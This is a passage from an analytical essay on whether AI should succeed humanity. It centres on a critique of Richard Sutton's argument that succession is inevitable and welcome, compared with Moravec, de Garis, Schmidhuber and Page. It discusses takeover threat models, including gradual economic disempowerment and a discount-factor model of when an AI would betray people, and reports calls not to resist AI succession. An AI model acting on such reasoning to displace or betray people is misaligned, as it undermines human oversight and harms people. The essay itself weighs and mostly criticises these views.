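Babies and some people with severe brain damage aren't persons in this sense, so Kagan suggested that it also matters whether someone *could have been* a person. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer responded that a closely related view was already common in natural law ethics and had drawn plenty of criticism. That view gives extra weight to members of a species whose typical adults are persons. Kagan's suggestion is especially odd when applied to software, because engineers could have trained almost any large network differently. If any network can be a person, perhaps nearly all of them could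 have been.

Kagan's view gives some support to both sides of the dispute between Page and Musk. A digital person would have the same moral standing as Superman, so Page would be right that being made of silicon doesn't justify mistreating it. But most people who cheer for Superman would object if he decided to replace the human race, for reasons unrelated to his being an alien.

### What would a successor need?

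Alexander asks what would make a future without humans in charge worth wanting, and compares two scenarios. In one, AIs resemble the robots of science fiction, live peacefully beside us for a while, and then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about philosophy and remember us fondly. In the other, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, without being conscious of any of it. He expects something in between by default.

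Alexander's first requirement is consciousness, because a universe without it might be a total loss. He also wants successors to be distinct individuals, and isn't sure whether many copies of one model would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that the swarm-like nature of today's leading systems makes them poor candidates for personhood, even if they are conscious. Alexander's third requirement is an interest in art, science and philosophy. Any machine with ambitious goals will study physics because it helps achieve them, but the machine may have no use for music.

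These are human tastes, and Williams would have pointed out that we have no others to judge by. The same is true of Page's reported hopes for digital life. Anyone who prefers a galaxy of curious, happy robots to one full of paperclips is judging the future by human values, so doing that can't in itself be a prejudice.

Alexander doubts that people will escape the problem by merging with AI, as Minsky hoped. He says that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He also notes that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. The gun example is less convincing, since many people are glad to have pacemakers and cochlear implants. However, those devices restore ordinary abilities and don't help anyone keep up with a superintelligence.

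Even successors that met every requirement would leave him uneasy. He imagines a fleet of aliens, conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want to stop them. He reasons that rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of merit, and that aliens who would kill us for our planet aren't as superior as they think.

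This is a good reason to resist a violent succession, but it doesn't cover a peaceful one. In Alexander's happier story, humans may die out because they find robots more attractive than each other, and nobody's rights are violated. Someone who still finds that ending sad has to appeal to Cohen's attachment to what already exists or Williams's loyalty to the species. Alexander is willing to consider giving up the future to AI if AI doesn't take it by force. He argues that making a successor we could be proud of requires the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate, and that people can do that work only while they still have control.

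## What do reinforcement-learning pioneers say about succession?

Richard Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and that people should welcome it. The two researchers most closely associated with his work don't seem to share his enthusiasm. Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with him, and David Silver, Sutton's former student who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, signed a 2023 statement that treats human extinction from AI as a serious risk.

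### Sutton's statements, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Sutton gave a talk called "AI Succession" at a conference in Shanghai. According to *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), he said that people shouldn't fear or resist succession, and that "we should embrace it and prepare for it". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes another line from the talk, that AI systems "could displace us from existence". The phrase comes from Moravec's *Robot*, which Sutton was probably quoting. He evidently didn't think the possibility of displacement was a reason to resist succession.

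Sutton sounded milder in a Toronto discussion the same year, which the graduate student Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat summarizes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are best. He didn't want self-driving cars to choose their own goals, but he thought people might treat some advanced AI systems as citizens instead of tools. Keeping powerful ones as slaves, he thought, would be wrong. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so they could live with AI in the same way.

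Sutton describes AIs both as fellow citizens, who would live beside us, and as successors, who would take our place, without settling what would happen to people. He gave his fullest argument about succession in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. He still held his view in February 2026, when the abstract of his UCLA talk, *The future of AI* (2026), described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. His later appearances that year were mostly about engineering. At MIT in May, he said the core of an AI might fit in "something like five pages of code", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

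### Four steps to succession

Sutton told Patel that his argument has four parts:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

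He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is "sort of inevitable". Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion.

A four-step argument can show that something is inevitable only if each step is very reliable. If each step were 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For succession to be 99% likely, each step would have to be about 99.75% likely. Sutton calls the steps "clear and sure to happen", but he defends them only briefly.

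The conclusion also covers more than it seems to, because Sutton counts a world run by people who have improved their own brains as succession. Someone who dreads extinction might be quite happy with that world. An opponent could therefore accept the whole argument and still try to make sure that the successors are human.

### Could people agree to stop?

Plenty of evidence supports the first step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, yet his company keeps building more capable systems. The paper describes this as a collective action problem. A company that stops alone loses its position but reduces the danger only a little, because its rivals carry on.

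Appeals to stop haven't worked so far. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in early 2023, but its letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The institute tried again in October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote the profile of de Garis, discusses Anthropic's account of what a credible pause would need. Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. Goertzel points out that Anthropic concedes that comparable arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". He adds that missiles don't make anybody rich, but poor countries would be giving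 up a technology that could make them rich.

But people can agree on one prohibition without agreeing about how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything in 1987 and still signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Almost every government has agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would have one practical advantage, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity can still choose not to build superintelligence. None of this proves that a ban would hold, and the missile treaty collapsed in 2019, but it does mean that stopping without a world government is difficult rather than impossible.

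A temporary agreement would also matter, because Sutton's argument has no deadline. If the chance of succession is the same every year, the average wait is 25 years at 4% a year and 100 years at 1%. Succession is eventually certain in both cases, but at the lower rate it would come several generations later on average.

Sutton often says that humanity isn't in control, and his interview with Dan Faggella, The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024), is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history. Both are partly right. Nobody plans the traffic in a large city, but almost every car has a driver who wants to avoid a crash. The fact that nobody had ever been in charge of the traffic would be little comfort if machines drove all the cars for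 purposes of their own.

### Understanding intelligence and passing the human level

Sutton's third step looks much harder to dispute than his first, because nobody has found a reason why learning should stop at human level. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games and beat the world's best players. The later program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. Learning from results removes the limit that a system may reach when it runs out of human examples to copy. Aguirre objects that people ought to stop, which is compatible with thinking that they could go on.

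The second step of Sutton's argument is stronger than it needs to be, because people may build superintelligence without figuring out how intelligence works. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that something "fiendishly complex" is happening inside today's systems that people can't fully explain or predict. If he is right, succession could happen before people understand intelligence. Sutton's forecast would then be more likely to come true, but he would lose one of his main reasons for being proud of the succession.

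### How would intelligence become power?

Sutton doesn't explain to Patel how the fourth step works. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely linked. Presidents are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb didn't get to decide where to drop it. The link is much stronger when comparing species, since the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans do.

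Sutton's definition of intelligence suggests an explanation. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Steve Omohundro argued, and Hawking agreed, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. If they are right, an agent that is very good at achieving goals will probably be good at acquiring resources. But it might acquire them for somebody else, as a fund manager does for her clients. One reader in the discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objected that the goals in McCarthy's definition don't have to be the agent's own, and that "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable".

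AI built to serve people could still end up in control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects companies to freeze hiring because next year's AI workers will be better. He expects the people who keep their jobs to spend more and more time accepting an assistant's suggestions. Each decision to delegate makes sense by itself, and anyone who refuses falls behind.

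The effect could be large even if the advantage were modest. Suppose AI-run firms make up 1% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while firms run by people grow by 3%. The AI-run firms reach half of the economy when

(0.01 / 0.99) × (1.10 / 1.03)^*t* = 1,

which happens after about 70 years. People might still own every one of those firms. But owners who no longer understand what their firms are doing may find it hard to give them orders, or to know whether the firms are obeying.

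This makes the fourth step plausible as a tendency, but Duvenaud doesn't consider the outcome inevitable. He recommends tracking AI's influence, regulating it and strengthening people's ability to organize. Whether these measures can work again depends on how well people can coordinate, so the fourth step is no more certain than the first.

In the Toronto discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google responded to fears about the fourth step by saying there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he wanted to avoid dominance. But people hunted the moas of New Zealand to extinction within a few centuries of arriving, and Steller's sea cow was extinct within 27 years of Europeans discovering it. Sutton also can't take much comfort in the idea that intelligence doesn't lead to dominance, because he argues in his fourth step that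 it leads to power.

### From "inevitable" to "good"

Sutton sometimes separates his forecast of succession from his attitude toward it. He told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and that he was asking how people should feel about it. Three months earlier, he had left hardly any reason for caution when he told an audience in Singapore that the result would be an "unalloyed good" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025).

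*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) accuses Sutton, Schmidhuber and others of confusing evolution with progress, as if people should welcome whatever evolution tends toward. The complaint is fair, and Jastrow faced a similar one in 1982. The paper also responds to these thinkers' concern with the cosmic future. It argues that even if slower development meant losing a few colonized galaxies a year, a century's delay would lose a few hundred out of billions, a loss worth accepting to reduce the risk of ruining the rest.

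Sutton also has reasons for welcoming succession that don't depend on its being inevitable. He says people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building one would be a great success for both science and the humanities. In an interview for Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning*, given after he won the Turing Award, he also says that the more intelligence there is in the world, the better the world will be.

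The first is a good reason to do the research, but we could understand intelligence without putting it in charge. The second fits badly with his own definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because more of that ability improves the world only when the goals are good.

### Dust, stars, life and design

Sutton asks people to take the point of view of the universe. He described four great stages to Patel, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. The last change matters to him because it replaces replication with design. He says people can create other intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how the children's intelligence works. When people design an intelligence, they understand it, so they can change it in new ways and at different speeds. Eventually, he says, AIs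 will design other AIs.

Engineers can change a program faster than evolution can change a brain, but the kind of AI Sutton favors would be only partly designed. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that methods that learn and search with ever more computing power keep beating methods that rely on knowledge people have put in. He therefore wants an agent that contains nothing specific to the world and finds out everything for itself. People would design the five pages of code, but the agent's beliefs, habits and plans would come from its experience. Its makers, much like parents, might understand how it learns but have very little idea what it has learned.

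In a 2026 Sequoia podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that people won't teach every robot from scratch, because they can copy one that has already learned and let it continue from there. This copying is a form of replication, and it is more exact than biological reproduction.

Sutton told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn about distant subjects and then try to absorb what they had found. He warned that this could destroy the AI, since the new material might contain viruses or hidden goals and "you can lose your mind this way". The warning is sensible, and it also applies to humanity, which is about to admit powerful new minds whose goals it can't easily inspect.

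### Are they our children if we say so?

Moravec argued that machines are our children because they inherit our culture. Sutton told Patel that "it's our choice" whether to call AIs our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they aren't us and be horrified. He said he found this odd, because people hold their view so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice.

People can choose whom to count as family, as adoptive parents do, but the choice doesn't change how the new member will behave. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human. If we learned that the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them, even though they would literally be our own children. He concluded that kinship doesn't answer people's concerns about entities that they don't fully understand and that are gaining great power very fast.

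Sutton's first reply was that most people have little influence anyway, since they don't control the atom bombs and, even in a democracy, hardly control their governments. That is true, but people who can't control a government still care a great deal about who does. A German voter in 1932 had almost no individual influence, yet it mattered enormously to him which party won.

He then said that how people feel about change depends on how satisfied they are with the present, which he considers "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone in tsarist Russia could have been right that things were going badly and still have wanted to know what the Bolsheviks intended. Humanity's record is poor, but that is also a reason not to trust what humans will build next, since the same people and governments will be building it.

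Sutton next said he thinks people should avoid feeling entitled to the future just because they were here first, and should work on their own lives and families, which they can influence. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want something different, which leads to conflict. This is decent advice about politics in general, but it applies at least as much to the people building superintelligence, who are also making the future go one way for everybody. Parents who care about their families might reasonably want a say in that.

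Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children. They teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but don't plan their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton partly accepted this. He added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called that a very important point.

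The condition that succession be voluntary may be the most important thing he says in the interview, and it is hard to reconcile with his advice not to resist. If succession has to be voluntary, people must be free to refuse it, and at present they don't seem to be choosing it. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* that polling alongside the October 2025 call for a ban found that the public generally agreed with it.

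Sutton also doesn't say whose consent would count. If everyone had to agree, succession could hardly happen. If only buyers and sellers had to agree, their purchases could gradually displace people, as with Moravec's household robots. *Alignment and Succession* points out that this could happen without anyone violating the displaced people's property rights.

### Decentralized cooperation

Since 2025 Sutton has connected succession with a political argument. A profile by his institute, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, describes him as a libertarian, and he thinks the politics of AI resembles the politics of people. At a conference in May 2025, his examples of what he calls centralized control included calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. He said that fear drives these calls and compared them to tariffs and restrictions on speech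 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*). That September, in Shanghai, he said that certain organizations and people stoke the fear because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some people probably do benefit from fear, but others benefit from reassurance, including anyone with an AI company, as Sutton now has, having since co-founded Oak Lab.

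He wants decentralized cooperation instead, in which many people and AIs pursue different goals and find it worthwhile to work together. He told the Singapore audience that the danger comes from people. He said we should change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves, because they will cooperate if cooperation is rational in that world.

Reinforcement learning itself shows when this would work. Suppose an AI gains *L* at every step from cooperating with people, and loses this forever if it betrays them. With a discount of *γ* for each step of delay, the cooperation it would lose is worth

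*γL* / (1 − *γ*).

If *γ* is 0.9, that comes to 9*L*. An AI that gains 10 per step from people would betray them only for a prize of more than 90. But if it can do nearly everything itself and gains only 0.1 per step, a prize of 1 is enough. Cooperation protects people as long as they have something to offer or some way to punish betrayal, and succession would tend to take away both. Weak people live safely beside strong ones in a well-run country because central authorities, the police and courts, protect them.

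Sutton is right that a government with the power to stop AI research could abuse it. But leaving AI alone may not decentralize it. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's large, expensive systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, and warns that current trends "do not bode well for a more decentralized future". Sutton has tried to counter these trends. He co-founded the Openmind Research Institute in 2023, which gives away all its research. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Khurram Javed, his co-founder, says current technology can't do this, but thinks it may be possible in five to ten years. If they succeed, ordinary people could run such a mind at home, and a ban on superintelligence would be far harder to enforce.

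His position is a little strange because he begins from the fact that no authority can speak for humanity, yet he also urges people to "resist the calls for centralised control". If succession were inevitable, people would not need to resist the main thing that might prevent it.

### Barto and Silver

Barto and Silver both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is a single sentence, so their signatures don't show how likely they think extinction is or what they would do about it. But it is hard to imagine Sutton signing it, given his view that people exaggerate the danger.

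Barto was more specific in March 2025, when he and Sutton won the Turing Award. He said that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice, and compared it to building a bridge and testing it by letting people use it, according to Heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, which quoted the Financial Times. Two months later, Sutton listed safety requirements among his examples of centralized control. The two positions could be compatible, since engineers can take precautions without a legal requirement, but bridge safety isn't usually left to voluntary precautions.

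Silver's views are closer to Sutton's on the technical side. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argue that AI has nearly used up what it can learn from human data, and that future systems will learn mainly from acting in the world and observing the results. They don't argue in the paper that these systems should succeed humans. Sutton presented some of the paper's ideas in a talk, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

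"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also discusses safety in a way that Sutton's talks rarely do. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which pursue long-term goals by themselves will give people fewer chances to intervene, and may be harder to interpret if they stop thinking in human ways. They also see some advantages for safety. Experiments in the physical world take time, which could slow down an AI that was improving itself, and people could correct a badly chosen reward over time. For example, an agent told to make paperclips could learn from signs of human distress to stop long before it used up the Earth's resources.

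This plan gives people final authority over the agent's goals, at least for as long as it keeps taking their distress into account. In Toronto, Sutton had questioned whether people should have that much control over an AI's goals, so the joint paper may reflect Silver's caution more than Sutton's. Neither Silver nor Barto appears to have said publicly that machines should replace humanity. Signing the statement doesn't rule out holding that view, because a person can fear a bad successor and still hope for a good one.

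## How far do the reinforcement-learning pioneers continue the earlier views?

Of the three reinforcement-learning researchers, only Sutton continues the earlier views, and he has drawn directly on Moravec. He keeps most of Moravec's story about evolution and also calls the machines our offspring. But his claim of kinship is harder to defend, because Moravec thought the machines would be our children by inheriting human culture, whereas Sutton wants them to learn from their own experience instead of from human data.

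### Who took what from whom?

The plainest evidence of Moravec's influence is a chart in *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides for a talk by Sutton. He gave the talk in January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had organized. (The date comes from a list of Sutton's talks in a Korean blog post, *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*.) The chart showed that the computing power that $1,000 could buy was doubling every 18 months, and Sutton credited the figure to "Hans Moravec, 1998". It probably came from Moravec's 1998 paper on when computers would match the brain.

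Sutton went further in his 2023 talk in Shanghai. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* quotes him as saying that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The words come from a passage in *Robot* where Moravec explains that he isn't very alarmed by the prospect of displacement, because he considers the machines our progeny. Sutton was almost certainly reading the passage to his audience, so it is unfair to present the line as his own. But he clearly agreed with it, since he went on to say that people should embrace succession, and asked why anyone would want more intelligent beings "kept subservient to us".

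Sutton also mentioned Moravec in a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, transcribed as *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Patel remarked that AI can solve difficult math problems but, unlike every mammal, can't keep learning throughout its life. Sutton replied, "Moravec's paradox," the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. This is weaker evidence, because the phrase is common among AI researchers.

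For de Garis, Schmidhuber and Page, the evidence of influence is mostly resemblance. De Garis published his first article on artilects a year after Moravec's *Mind Children* came out, so he could easily have read the book. In August 1997 the cryptographer Hal Finney compared the two men on the Extropian mailing list, where transhumanists discussed the future. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) noted that both expected advanced machines to develop in space. But Moravec thought the machines would leave the Earth alone while they matured, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them. Finney's comparison is good, but it shows only that a well-informed reader noticed the likeness.

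Schmidhuber traces his ideas to his boyhood wish to build a better physicist than himself. Page has published nothing on the subject, but he had many opportunities to hear about it. While he was running Google, it bought DeepMind, whose first adviser was Sutton. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, did his doctoral research at Schmidhuber's institute in Switzerland. These connections don't show that Page took his views from Sutton or Schmidhuber.

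Even a citation might not settle the question. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Bostrom cited *Mind Children* in 2003, but not for an idea that Moravec had hinted at in the book and discussed in an interview. When someone later asked Bostrom how he had come up with the idea, he didn't mention Moravec. He may have forgotten that he got it from Moravec, or he may have arrived at it some other way.

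### The five positions

Page's entries in this table depend on other people's accounts, which disagree about what he expected to happen to humans.

| | Why succession is coming | What makes the successor valuable | What happens to humans | Can humans join? | What people should do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Computing gets cheaper, and companies and countries compete | It carries on human culture | A comfortable retirement, then the loss of the Earth | Yes, by uploading, but they must live in space | Build robots, and design their laws carefully |
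| De Garis | Curiosity, profit and military rivalry | Godlike intelligence | Perhaps extermination, probably after a war among themselves | Yes, but he doubts they would still be human | Debate the question before it is too late |
| Schmidhuber | Computing gets cheaper, and machines improve themselves | It takes the universe to greater complexity | They carry on, and AI mostly ignores them | Only by changing beyond recognition | Keep building AI, and avoid nuclear war |
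| Page (as reported) | Digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution | It can spread life through the galaxy | Merger, or an extinction that would be "fine" | Yes, by merging with machines | Let digital minds develop freely |
| Sutton | Nobody is in control, and intelligence gains power | It can design further intelligence | They become less important, and might die out | Yes, augmented humans count as successors | Share power with AI and resist central control |

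### The story they share

All five men place AI in a history much longer than that of computers. Moravec wrote in 1989 that once machines matched our minds, culture would break free of "its limiting Darwinian roots", and our descendants would design still smarter descendants of their own. Sutton's 2015 slides contain a timeline that runs from the Big Bang through the first replicators, language, farming and computers to superintelligence. He divides it into an Age of Replicators and an Age of Design. His account closely resembles Moravec's, but he didn't need to get the idea from Moravec. People were writing about machines that design better machines long before either man was born, and *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes today's debate as part of a conversation that has been going on for at least 150 years.

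The two histories also differ on heredity. In Moravec's genetic takeover, culture replaces DNA as the carrier of heredity, so the machines still inherit something. Sutton thinks replication itself may end, with AIs building new AIs. That makes "offspring" an odd word for them, since we don't usually use it for things that are designed and built.

From the cosmic point of view, human extinction looks small. In an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, David Price groups Sutton with Page and Moravec as "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Tegmark had grouped the same three men in 2017 as digital utopians. In excerpts published by Slashdot, Price asks Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", and that most species eventually go extinct. Moravec had already disclaimed any loyalty to DNA in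 the 1980s, and in 2026 he recalled thinking that no species lasts forever.

Sutton thought humanity's end would be acceptable on the condition that people really were "holding the universe back" from becoming as good as possible. This condition is much harder to meet than he seems to realize, because AIs could leave people the Earth and still have nearly all of the universe. People might hold the universe back by refusing to build AIs or by keeping them from leaving, but overcoming that resistance wouldn't require killing everyone.

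He also told Price that humans are the most interesting part of the universe now but may not always be. It isn't clear whose interest he meant. If he meant ours, we would have to exist to be interested. If he meant the AIs', they would have to be capable of interest, which raises the same worry about consciousness that Penrose raised against Moravec.

Price finds two value judgments behind such views, a distaste for the human body and a version of "might makes right". The distaste for the body fits Moravec fairly well. He told Platt that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist", because people need years of unnatural training and start to decline soon after they begin figuring things out. It fits Sutton badly, because he does not seem contemptuous of animal life. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human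 intelligence.

The second judgment fits Page's reported hope that the best intelligence would win, and Sutton's question of why AIs that are smarter than people shouldn't also be more powerful. But Sutton told his Puerto Rico audience that people must set up social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sharing power with AIs work out well, which someone who believed that might makes right wouldn't need.

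The five men also doubt, to varying degrees, that people can stop the process. Sutton seems to have become more certain over time. In 2015 he asked whether human-level AI was inevitable if it was possible, and answered "No", because humanity might destroy itself first. He put the chance of human-level AI at 90%. Ten years later he described succession to AI or augmented humans as inevitable. Succession to superintelligent AI requires that AI to arrive first, so either he had become more confident that it would or he was using "inevitable" loosely. More confidence would have been reasonable after that decade's progress.

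### Markets, war and consent

Moravec argued mainly from the price of computing and from competition, whereas Sutton's four-step argument begins with the lack of any central authority. Their views on the technology are closer. Moravec wrote in the abstract of his 1998 paper that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. According to Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017), Sutton thought better hardware was at least half the reason for progress in AI, and "The Bitter Lesson" also links progress to computing power. In 2015 Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, the date by which Moravec expected it.

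Sutton even shared Moravec's habit of extrapolating from charts. In his 2015 slides, he extended a graph of the best Go programs' strength to predict a computer world champion in 2025. Silver's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Extending the trend underestimated progress because it couldn't account for a method that nobody had yet made to work.

They disagree more about government. Moravec wanted laws that would tax robot companies, break up the largest and pay everybody a pension. A government would have to be very powerful to do this to companies run by superintelligent machines. According to NUS News, Sutton told the Singapore audience that cooperation is "the source of all that is good in the world" and that central authorities might become authoritarian. If people followed his advice, it is hard to see who would collect the taxes to fund the pensions Moravec wanted.

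Sutton is also more troubled than Moravec by the idea of robots as servants. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec calls the first household robots "literal-minded slaves" and says they won't stay soulless for long, but he doesn't suggest that their owners should feel uneasy. Sutton defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will. He told the Puerto Rico conference that many of those present were "trying to make slavery work", and warned that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries.

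His warning is sensible for machines whose goals conflict with their work. But Moravec planned robots that would learn to enjoy doing their work well, and by Sutton's definition such a robot isn't a slave, because nobody has to coerce it. Many safety researchers hope to build something similar. One can still object that it is degrading to design a mind to enjoy serving, but that is no reason to expect a revolt. The real danger is that the designers will fail to give the machine the goals they intended.

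De Garis and Sutton both start from the fact that people disagree about the future, but de Garis infers that they will fight over AI, while Sutton infers that nobody will be able to stop it. If nearly every government eventually sided with the Terrans, as de Garis expected, humanity would come close to agreeing on whether to stop AI, and Sutton's argument depends on disagreement about that. But the Terrans may never be strong enough to attack if governments stay as divided as Sutton thinks.

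Sutton differs from both de Garis and Moravec in hoping that change will be voluntary. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, quotes Moravec as writing that, in the long run, survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing". Competitors and predators keep improving, so even people who had achieved practical immortality would have to keep up with them to survive. If Moravec is right, people could consent to the first step toward succession, but competition would increasingly determine the later ones. Sutton has given no reason to think that free choice would survive among competing superintelligences.

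### Inherited culture or experience?

Moravec thought a machine would be our descendant because it would take up our culture. By that reasoning, a machine that had learned nothing from us would not be our descendant, even if we had built it.

Sutton doesn't regard culture as an important foundation for intelligence. Patel put to him the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that young seal hunters in the Arctic have to begin by copying their elders. Hunting seals takes many steps, from finding the animal to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no single person could reason them all out. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He described language as "a small veneer on the surface", and said we should pay less attention to what distinguishes humans from other animals.

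Sutton may be right about how minds work. A squirrel sees, remembers, plans and learns from its mistakes, and engineers still can't build a machine that does all this as well. But whether the machines would be humanity's children or just new animals depends on the part of us that we don't share with squirrels. On Moravec's account, only that part would make the machines ours, and Sutton treats it as a veneer.

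AlphaZero is a small example of what such a machine might inherit. It learned chess without studying any human games, and Sutton told Patel how much he admired its patience in sacrificing pieces for a better position. It also rediscovered many of the openings that masters had worked out over centuries. So a machine can come to resemble us without learning from us, if it faces the same problem and there are good solutions to find. An experiential AI would presumably rediscover arithmetic and the laws of motion in this way. But it wouldn't rediscover much of what people hope to hand down, such as the *Odyssey* or the custom of burying the dead, because nothing in the physical world would lead it there.

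Language models, which learn by predicting human text, fit Moravec's description much better. Sutton mainly objects that they mimic people. He told Patel that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they have no real goals. Patel disagreed, pointing to the models' success at mathematical problems. Whoever is right, copying people is one of the main ways culture passes from one generation to the next, so the mimicry that Sutton considers a flaw in their intelligence is what would qualify them as heirs.

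Language models aren't perfect heirs. Sutton told Sequoia that a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, never change while it is talking to people. A child who learned everything from books and stopped learning at eighteen would be poorly suited to carry on a family's traditions. Moravec wanted machines to add to our culture as well as preserve it, so his view of machines as our descendants also requires the continual learning that Sutton emphasizes. A machine that has absorbed everything people have written has also absorbed their cruelty and lies, so its developers have to decide which parts of the inheritance to encourage.

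### What Sutton could reply

Sutton could say that he never based kinship on inheritance, since he told Patel that we can choose whether to call AIs our offspring. But that gives no reason to choose either way. He could make a better reply, though he doesn't seem to have done so.

Human babies don't begin with any culture either. The Tech (2026) reports that at his MIT lecture in May 2026, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and asking, in effect, what it could do with each one. His proposed design, called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", works similarly. The agent detects a feature of its surroundings and sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about. Solving the problem gives it an option, or way of behaving, and it then learns to predict what using the option will do. Sutton insisted to Patel that babies learn mainly by trying things, and that nobody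 shows an infant how to move its eyes. But babies still learn their parents' language and songs, because they try things in a world full of people.

A machine could grow up in the same way. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. He told Sequoia that other people's minds matter to us and that we cannot learn what is in them from a simulation. An assistant that had to satisfy people would therefore have to learn a great deal about them from experience. It could also read books and check their claims. Sutton says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and that it should complement what an agent goes on to learn.

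Such a machine might even be a better heir than a language model. If it had made promises to people, broken one and had to win back their trust, it would know something about promises that is hard to learn from reading, even from the millions of sentences about them that a language model has read.

This is a good reply, because learning from experience needn't exclude inheriting a culture. But the machine's kinship with us would depend on its upbringing, and Sutton's plans leave that almost entirely unspecified. According to the abstract of a 2022 talk, his research program "expends no effort trying to capture domain knowledge", meaning what people already know about particular subjects. Babies are also born with genes that make them want company and approval, whereas Sutton's agent would have only the reward its makers chose. It would learn from its broken promise only if it needed people's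 trust, and a superintelligence might not need it.

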